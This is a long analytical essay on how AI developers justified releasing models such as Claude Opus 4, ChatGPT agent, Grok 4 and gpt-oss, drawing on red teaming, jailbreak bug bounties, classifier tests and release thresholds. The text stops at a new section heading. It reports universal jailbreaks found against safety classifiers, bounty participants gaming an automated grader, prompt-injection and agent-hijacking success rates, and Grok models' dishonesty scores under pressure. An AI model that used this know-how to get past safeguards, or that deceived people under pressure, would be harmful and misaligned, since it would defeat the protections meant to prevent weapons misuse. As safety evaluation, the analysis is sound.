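Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives its main conclusions in words, with headings that describe harms as "low" or "likely to be mitigated" and a severe form of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely". The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, so the overall conclusion is partly a matter of impression.

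The report's section on misalignment uses arithmetic much like that of Clymer and colleagues. It breaks risk into the probability of a problem, the expected harm if it occurs and the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. As thezvi points out, this breakdown is true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic states its conclusions about them in phrases such as "somewhat likely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes the treatment of chemical and biological weapons, where jailbreaks matter most, as less formalised.

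Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards behind this rating include classifiers tested through bug bounties and other red teaming, fixes for jailbreaks that Anthropic finds, and searches for widely available universal jailbreaks. Anthropic also pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. These measures closely resemble the continued monitoring that Clymer and colleagues recommend, but the report rates the risk in words rather than as a number.

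In August, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February to "low" because of a gap in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) described this gap as the most serious matter in the report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages.

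No amount of red teaming the classifiers would have revealed this, because the classifiers weren't running. In the uplift model, the evasion time for these contractors was close to zero. Clymer and colleagues include a claim that safeguards will stay in place, but they support it with the developer's own procedures and the view that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. Anthropic's gap came from an internal setting, so a safety case should include regular checks that every route to the model has the safeguards the red team tested.

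Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people sent during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Finding no misusers among 50,000 vetted contractors is useful evidence about how rare attackers are, but it can't determine the number the uplift model needs. Even if the review would have caught every misuser, the upper limit on the misuse rate is about 6 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, which would allow about 6,000 misusers among 100 million users. Vetted contractors may also differ from the public.

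The change from "very low" to "low" also doesn't tell readers whether Anthropic thinks the risk was twice as high as it had believed or 20 times as high. On misalignment, Anthropic likewise moved from "very low" to "low", but added that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating and that the change reflected uncertainty. A numerical range could have shown this by keeping the same central estimate and raising the upper end. The numbers would be rough, and a single figure such as $50 million would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But a range published with its main assumptions would let outsiders see which assumption they disagreed with.

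Neither paper reports a release that relied on its method. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on existing Claude models, and Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case for an imaginary developer, using example inputs. For now, the forecasts are better suited to deciding how many more requests to test, and the uplift model to finding the assumptions on which a release depends. Neither is accurate enough to be the sole basis for a release decision unless its estimate is far above or below the limit.

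## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards as a condition of release in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI made the release of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent conditional on adequate safeguards against weapons misuse. Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous enough to need those safeguards. Both relied on red teaming, repairs and judgement, and neither set a numerical limit on expected harm.

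### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required ASL-3 for models that could "significantly assist" people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

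Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. The model was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 at some related tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic therefore could not rule the capability out and treated the threshold as reached. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

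The case for this precaution is that capability tests take longer to give a clear result as a model approaches a threshold. Unnecessary safeguards waste some computing power and inconvenience some biologists, but that is much better than discovering too late that the safeguards were needed. Anthropic also wanted practice at running them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

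But treating a model as dangerous only helps if the safeguards work, so the release depended mostly on the evidence about them.

### What the standard required

ASL-3 required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. The policy listed seven criteria: threat modelling, several layers of defence, red teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, vetting of trusted users, and equivalent protection on other companies' platforms. The red teaming had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. A footnote left open how many hours of testing this would take, what access testers should have, and what would count as a pass.

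Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, while acknowledging that stricter readings are possible. Anthropic explained that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it wrote the policy, and that it had committed to changing this. The goal is sensible, but "significant obstacles" is a weaker requirement than "highly unlikely", and Anthropic chose it in the same report that argues it met the standard.

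The classifiers also covered fewer kinds of weapons than the threshold did. Anthropic described them in its announcement as blocking "harmful CBRN information", but wrote in a footnote to the longer report that they initially covered only biological weapons. Someone who read only the announcement would probably have thought they covered chemical and nuclear weapons too.

### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

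The main safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, a system that checks what users send and what the model answers. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described two tests, and Anthropic then ran a public demonstration.

| Test | Classifiers | Attack | Result |
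|---|---|---|---|
| First bug bounty | Prototype for CBRN weapons | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test | Later version for chemical weapons | 10,000 generated prompts | ASR of 86% without classifiers, 4.4% with them |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Version for chemical weapons | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |

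For the bug bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions, although nine showed it answering more than six. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited the automated grader, for instance with very long answers, so these partial successes may overstate what an attacker would have learned.

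The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. The version in the automated test was far more practical, raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and computing costs by 23.7%. But that test used only generated prompts, with no human attackers trying to adapt to the system.

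Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the results on 3 February, said that the prototype was "robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming" and that the updated version had "similar robustness on synthetic evaluations" with few drawbacks. Both statements are accurate, but a quick reader could conclude that a practical system had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, which Anthropic had not shown.

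The public demonstration opened the same day. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The participants had advantages that real attackers would lack, since an automated grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

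These results are not enough to conclude that the demonstration system was weaker than the prototype. The prototype's bounty found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to one per 1,600 hours. If the prototype had yielded one per 3,700 hours, as the demonstration did, the bounty would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The 28% figure assumes that hours in the two tests were equally productive, which they probably weren't.

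### How the public claim changed

On 3 February, Anthropic had warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, so the demonstration did not disprove the original claim. On 13 February, it added to the same post that one person had succeeded "using a universal jailbreak", and concluded more modestly that the classifiers "can help mitigate these risks". In a later post on the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic wrote that the first generation "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks.

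The best version of the claim appeared in the May safeguards report, where Anthropic wrote that finding universal jailbreaks "requires substantial effort from skilled red teamers". Anthropic reported that, of the 339 participants who got past the first question, four answered all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the mean was 50. Unlike a claim that nobody has found a jailbreak, a claim about effort can remain true after someone finds one.

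The mean of 50 hours covers only the people who succeeded. Dividing the total of 3,700 hours by the four successes gives about 925 hours per success, which is a better estimate of what a randomly chosen participant would need. A talented attacker would need closer to 50 hours, and is probably the one to worry about, because a single person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else.

### The evidence for Opus 4 itself

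None of these tests used the classifiers deployed with Opus 4. Those classifiers were smaller than the earlier ones and had to produce fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust.

It therefore ran new tests before release. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the first bounty. Both tests used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect scores on such attacks often fail when attackers adapt.

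Human testers also attacked the updated system through another bug bounty, which Anthropic launched in May, and US and UK government testers evaluated several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic reported that its bounty and other red teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that effective remedies were available for all of them. It did not report the number of jailbreaks or the hours of testing, so outsiders could not tell how small the number was.

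*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reported on a bounty for classifiers of this generation guarding Sonnet 3.7. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours. The paper doesn't date the campaign, so some of the vulnerabilities may have been found after Opus 4's release.

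Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. In one trial, 24 people without biology experience tried to plan how to acquire a virus. The eight who used a working jailbreak on a model with safeguards did no better than the eight who had only internet search, while the eight who used a model without safeguards did significantly better. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic warned against generalising the result to other jailbreaks.

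The warning was justified. Cunningham and colleagues tested Opus 4 on difficult science questions with four possible answers, where guessing gives 25%. It normally scored 74.2%. One kind of jailbreak reduced its score to 32.3%, close to guessing, but another reduced it only to 49%, so an attacker who can choose between them will prefer the second.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 36 to 73 days a year. The company considered this acceptable because it expected attackers to need help over weeks or months. For example, someone who needed 30 days of help would take 150 to 300 days to get it.

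The weak point is that Anthropic also expected attackers to need only "dozens of queries", which a person could ask in an afternoon. It argued that someone working for months would benefit more from continuing advice than from one long session. That is plausible, but Anthropic admitted that it had no confident view and that its protection was weaker against brief use.

In the same report, Anthropic promised to check that safeguards worked consistently across products, and predicted that periods without working classifiers would be rare. The gap on its contractor platforms began that month and lasted until April 2026. An error of this kind had already appeared in the first bug bounty, when one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a bug that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a paper about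 classifiers, but a release decision has to cover the whole product.

### ChatGPT agent and the UK institute's seven attacks

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The company's April 2025 framework instead allowed it to release a model rated High if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, on 17 July. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but would treat it as having High capability in biology as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran two automated monitors on all traffic, and reviewed and banned suspicious accounts.

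The card reports lower safety rates on harder tests. The model gave safe answers to between 98.8% and 100% of ordinary harmful requests, depending on the category. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-related doctorates, the model alone answered safely 87.9% of the time. The second monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content in its own difficult test. The share that gets past both can't be estimated by multiplying the two failure rates, which gives about 2%, because the tests used different material and a prompt that fools the model may be more likely to fool the monitor.

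Outside testers reported the following before launch:

| Testers | Findings | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 experts with biosafety-related doctorates | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded its risk thresholds | Patched each one or judged the content allowed |
| FAR.AI, 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers but not all | No fix described |
| UK AI Security Institute, four rounds | Seven universal attacks | Patched all seven, with further testing to follow |

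FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. Finding no complete bypass in 40 hours is weak evidence, since that result is compatible with a rate of one every 13 hours.

The institute's results are more worrying and more useful. It first tested an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, and its attacks later worked on early versions of the agent. When OpenAI published the card, it had patched all seven but had not yet shared the updated system with the institute, so the public got the final version before the institute had retested it.

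According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 by September. It thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of its testing, it could still find universal attacks, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably lose their account before finding one.

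After launch, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in the agent. Combined with a hijacking attack, they could let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack was unrelated to biology, and the precautionary High classification had not required any particular level of protection against it.

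OpenAI's card lists the remaining risks as unknown universal jailbreaks, disputed policy boundaries, harmful details spread across several harmless-looking answers, dangerous text that might briefly appear while the agent works, and misuse by trusted customers. OpenAI judged each risk small enough to release the agent. For the risk of details spread across answers, it cited a study in which novices took two quizzes on biological agents. With ChatGPT agent they averaged 50.5% on one and 36.9% on the other, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% without it. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, and a one-hour quiz is a poor measure of how much the agent would help with a project lasting months.

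Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI went too far in claiming that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied, as long as its protections are in place. OpenAI could not know this, and its list of remaining risks contradicts it. The evidence supported a weaker claim, that OpenAI expected users to find this difficult and expected that it would usually detect those who tried.

The biosecurity organisation NTI praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive proof of danger, but the review *ChatGPT Agent* criticised the company for not saying whether it had met its own High standard for security. OpenAI soon gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary classification. If every new model gets it, readers will learn little from the label about what a model can do, and the quality of the safeguards will matter even more.

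### What a repaired jailbreak shows

Both companies had a rule of finding jailbreaks, fixing them and testing again. A successful fix shows that the developer can block that jailbreak, but it is less clear what it implies about jailbreaks nobody has found. Finding seven could mean that seven fewer remain, or that the system has many more.

There is some evidence that repairs generalise. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier ones. The attack success rate on the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, although deploying it could take days. But the later attackers had not faced the new classifier, and real attackers would adapt to it. The repair also raised the false alarm rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so a developer can't keep patching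 without eventually blocking a lot of legitimate work.

Anthropic's later bounties give a longer record. The table shows the results that Cunningham and colleagues report for four successive systems.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
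| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The discovery rate fell by almost three quarters, which suggests that finding and fixing vulnerabilities works. The last row is less certain than it looks, because at the original rate 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards over the same period.

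The third row matters most for the wording of public claims. No participant in that bounty found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The claim "Our bug bounty found no universal jailbreak" would therefore have been true even though the system had one.

Developers could estimate how many jailbreaks remain by comparing independent teams, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing them. If one team finds a jailbreaks, another finds b, and m are the same, the estimated total is:

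Total ≈ a × b ÷ m

Suppose one team finds seven jailbreaks and another finds five. If four overlap, the estimated total is about nine, and the teams have found eight of them. If only one overlaps, the estimated total is 35, and they have found 11. The true total is probably higher in both cases, since some jailbreaks are harder to find and both teams will tend to miss those. Neither company published the overlap between its testers' findings, although doing so would have taken little effort.

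### When to stop testing

Developers cannot wait to release a model until no jailbreaks remain. They could instead require a minimum number of testing hours without a new universal jailbreak. The count should restart after each significant change to the safeguards, because earlier testing was of a different system. To show with 95% confidence that testers find fewer than one new universal jailbreak per 500 hours, a developer would need about 1,500 hours of testing in which none is found.

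Another possible rule, based on the institute's observation about moderation flags, would compare how many flags an attacker typically sets off while finding a jailbreak with how many lead to a ban. If those numbers were 200 and 20, for example, most attackers would be banned before they found one, unless they could easily open new accounts. The rule would account for both the strength of the classifiers and the speed of enforcement. OpenAI did not publish either flag count.

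A developer can also check its repairs separately from the search for new vulnerabilities. The search should continue after release, as it did for both models. Checking repairs is much quicker, so for a model the developer is treating as High, it seems reasonable to require the original testers to retry their attacks, with some variations, on the exact version the public will get. OpenAI did not report such a check for ChatGPT agent. Something as mundane as a configuration problem can prevent this kind of check, as happened later when the institute tried to verify the safeguards of GPT-5.5.

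### Later changes to the policies

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the structure behind the Opus 4 decision with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). According to AiNews, the company thought that ASL-3 had sped up work on safeguards, but that it was still hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry (AI Productivity, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*). The main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cover those recommendations, a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, and an appendix contains notes on the ASLs.

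Release now depends more on an overall argument about risk than on meeting a named standard. This avoids the question of whether "significant obstacles" counted as "robust", but gives outsiders less to hold Anthropic to. External review could partly make up for this. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

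OpenAI kept its April 2025 framework, added the residual-risk rule in May 2026, and told Axios and others in August that it was rewriting the framework. When the framework was first published, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that it was not much of a commitment because it did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. The ChatGPT agent release illustrates the problem, since seven patched attacks and an unfinished retest were enough to pass, and the framework sets no minimum.

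## Grok 4 and gpt-oss: a fixed numerical limit and a comparison with existing models

In August 2025, two companies published release tests that were more specific than a promise of adequate safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical limit on how often its Grok models could answer dangerous questions. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible, then compared it with existing models.

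### A limit of 1 in 20

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, made deployment conditional on "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries come from an internal biology and chemistry benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, contained only placeholders, such as 15% on a public virology test.

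The limit came too late to affect the release of Grok 4. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page dates the release to 9 July, and a week later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticised the company for publishing no system card. The card and the framework are dated six weeks after the release.

Failing the test would not necessarily have blocked a release either. xAI wrote that the expected benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark, and gave the example of a model with dangerous hacking abilities that mostly helped defenders.

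### Grok 4's results

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) shows why the safeguards mattered. Without them, Grok 4 scored 60% to 71% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts scored 22.1%. The table gives the results with safeguards.

| Test | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 Web |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries as written, share answered | 0% | 0% |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 1% |
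| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 1% | |
| AgentHarm (malicious tasks for agents, no jailbreak) | 14% | |
| AgentDojo (prompt injection), ASR | 2% | |

The first three rows are far below 5%, but they come from a different test. Its queries showed clear intent to commit a wide range of crimes, and a careful attacker would hide that intent. The review *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI gave no result for the biology and chemistry benchmark, so readers could not tell whether Grok 4 met the limit. The 14% on AgentHarm is nearly three times the limit, but the limit didn't cover that test.

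The results may also describe a safer product than the one xAI released in July. xAI credited much of the improvement to a refusal policy in the system prompt, and according to the review, it apparently added instructions against misuse to that prompt in late August. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that earlier cards had mistakenly reported refusal results for English prompts only. The Grok 4 card had described a test in six languages.

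### Do attacks count?

xAI did not specify whether the limit applied to queries with jailbreaks. The Grok 4.1 results show how much this matters. The input filter, a classifier that blocks restricted queries before the model sees them, missed 3% of biology queries as written and 20% of those with an added attack. For chemistry, it missed 0% and 12%. The filter alone would therefore meet the limit if attacks didn't count, and miss it by a wide margin if they did.

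The model may still refuse a query that gets past the filter. In the broader test of harmful queries, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of them. As with ChatGPT agent's two layers of defence, multiplying the filter's failure rate by the model's would not give a reliable combined rate. xAI could have found the combined rate by testing the whole system on the restricted queries, with and without attacks, but it did not publish such a figure.

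### What a 5% answer rate permits

The limit also doesn't account for retries. Suppose a product is at the limit, and each attempt at a restricted query independently has a 5% chance of getting an answer. The chance of getting at least one answer in k attempts is then 1 − 0.95^k, which first exceeds 50% at 14 attempts.

| Answer rate per attempt | Success within 14 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
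|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 87% |
| 5% | 51% | 99% |
| 20% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Fourteen attempts might take only a few minutes, so a 5% limit offers little protection against anyone who can keep trying. Banning accounts would help. If xAI banned users after five restricted queries, each account would have a 23% chance of getting an answer before the ban. But the limit doesn't account for bans, so a product would get the same score with strict enforcement as with none.

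The calculation changes if the 5% is an average over very different queries. Suppose a benchmark has 200 restricted queries and an attacker needs answers to 20 of them. If every query has a 5% chance of working on each attempt, the attacker will need about 400 attempts on average to get all 20. If ten queries always work and the other 190 never do, anyone can get those ten answers on the first attempt, but retrying the others is useless. The product is safer in the second case unless the ten answers include the steps that attackers find hardest. Publishing the highest answer rate for any single query alongside the average would help distinguish the two cases.

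The number of queries also matters, and xAI has not published it. If a model answered three of 100 restricted queries, its measured rate would be 3%, but the true rate for similar queries could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence.

A more basic weakness is that the limit applies to the share of queries a model answers, regardless of how much harm the answers could do. A model that gives excellent answers to 4% of the queries could pass, even though it is far more capable than one that knows little biology and fails because it gave useless answers to 6%. As models improve, a model could provide more uplift while staying within the same 5% limit.

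### The case for a public number

Even so, a numerical limit has advantages over OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. A company that commits to a limit before testing can't lower its standard afterwards without people noticing. Outsiders can also write their own restricted queries and count how many the model answers. They can't repeat xAI's test because the benchmark is private. Publishing it would give attackers a list of useful questions, but SecureBio or a government institute could still run it and publish the answer rate.

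The same framework also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. xAI then reported 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. Because xAI published both the limit and the scores, readers could see that the newer model was more dishonest and had passed by one percentage point. They could also see that 50% was a very lenient limit.

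*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the 1-in-20 rule would be "on the right track but not effective" even if it included jailbreaks. I'm inclined to keep the number and define it better.

A clearer version could require that testers of a stated skill level get useful answers to fewer than 5% of the restricted queries when they have 100 attempts per query and face the usual account bans.

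### xAI drops the limit

xAI (2025) kept the limit word for word in December, in a new version of the framework written to comply with California's law on frontier AI. The limit was still there in April 2026, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again gave no result for it, stating only that the filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge.

In the card, xAI instead compared Grok 4.20 with existing models. It wrote that the model, with its safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations, and that its hacking abilities did not exceed the current frontier. The safeguard results weaken the first claim. Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, compared with 14% for Grok 4, and its attack success rate on AgentDojo was 33%, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

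xAI (2026) removed the numerical limit in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. The company now releases a model if it judges the remaining risks "acceptable", after considering the scale and probability of harm. This judgement can take account of attackers, retries and uplift, which the old limit left out, but outsiders can no longer check a model against a stated figure.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* nevertheless contains figures much closer to what the old limit required. With all safeguards on, the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries, which leaves about 2% and 3%. Under a broad set of jailbreaks, it complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused. That figure is an average over many attacks, so it is compatible with FAR.AI's estimate of under $300 for a reliable jailbreak.

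### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI could not use an answer-rate limit for gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released on 5 August 2025. Both are open-weight models, so attackers can remove the safeguards and OpenAI can't withdraw downloaded copies. OpenAI therefore had to base the case for release on what a model could do after an attacker had modified it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this on the larger model. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another on hacking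 challenges.

The team asked whether the modified models reached OpenAI's High threshold and whether they were more capable than the open models people could already download. To answer the first question, the team mainly compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided, and the modified gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. Its score rose only slowly with repeated attempts, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

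The comparison with open models was less clear. On three of the four biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came close to the modified gpt-oss. On the fourth, which covers mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-oss was significantly better than all three, even before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. That is a reasonable reading of the average, but novices may most need help with practical troubleshooting.

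OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The test against the High threshold probably understates what gpt-oss can do, because OpenAI had limited training data and simple tools, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, to review its methods rather than repeat the training, which it said would have taken too many resources. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and created the test that uses unpublished procedures. It declined to use a stronger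 answer-selection method on every test because it expected little gain.

METR's (2025) more serious objection was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. The lack of public criteria weakens the argument that gpt-oss was safe because it scored below o3. METR noted that o3 was close to the threshold and had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to fix faulty laboratory protocols. Much of the case for release therefore depended on one test, and an earlier version of that test had contained errors that OpenAI had to correct.

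METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for improvements it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's statement before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, although METR says its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its experiments, but it is not an endorsement of the release.

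### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit asks whether a model's risk is below a fixed level T. A relative limit asks whether the model adds less than some amount d to the risk from models that already exist:

Absolute: R(new model) < T

Relative: R(new model) − R(existing models) < d

OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss correspond to these two limits. The comparison with existing models matters more for open models because nobody can recall the ones already released. If an equally capable model is available for download, blocking a new one protects almost nobody and may send users to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

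A relative limit can fail because the baseline rises as more capable models are released. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a scale of dangerous capability, severe risk begins at 60, and a new release may score up to five points above the best existing model. Five developers could in turn release models scoring 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60. Each would pass, but the last would reach the level of severe risk. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

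The baseline changed even while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. The new comparison was fair, but it strengthened the case for release even though the model's abilities had not changed.

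An absolute limit avoids this ratchet, but it can block a model that adds nothing to what is already available. In the example, once a model scoring 60 is available, a limit of 60 would still stop every later model that matches it. xAI's framework dealt with a similar problem by letting its models answer restricted requests when the information was easy to find elsewhere. This is sensible for a textbook fact, but the exception grows as dangerous information becomes easier to find, including from other AI models.

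The argument that "other models can do this too", which resurfaced in 2026 over Claude Fable 5, also needs more support than similar test scores. One of two models with similar scores may be cheaper to run, easier to modify or less prone to errors. A closed model is a poor baseline for an open one because the closed model's developer can still ban users and repair its safeguards.

For open models, the best rule is probably to require both tests, as OpenAI in effect did, and to measure the increase from a fixed date as well as from the latest competitor. In the invented example, a cap of ten points above the original score of 40 would have stopped the third release, which scored 52. If another company has already crossed the absolute limit, a developer may still have a good argument for releasing a similar model, but it should say openly that it is making an exception instead of describing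 the model as low-risk.

### Both models since 2025

xAI has moved closer to the frontier since Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, places the new model second only to Claude Opus 5 on two tests of professional work. A developer in that position can make less use of the argument that its model adds nothing, because fewer models are ahead of it.

The relative case for gpt-oss has probably become stronger because newer open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro have appeared, but the absolute case may have weakened. People who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can apply training methods and tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested it, so OpenAI's original worst-case estimate may no longer hold.

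## Claude Fable 5: the evidence and the claims at release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Without safeguards, the underlying model wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on recently patched flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's most capable public model until then. Anthropic therefore could not argue that the model lacked dangerous abilities, and the case for release depended on how hard the safeguards were to break. Anthropic reported its tests of the safeguards quite carefully in the system card, but the claims became less accurate in the launch post, the press and Anthropic's later statements.

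### One model in two forms

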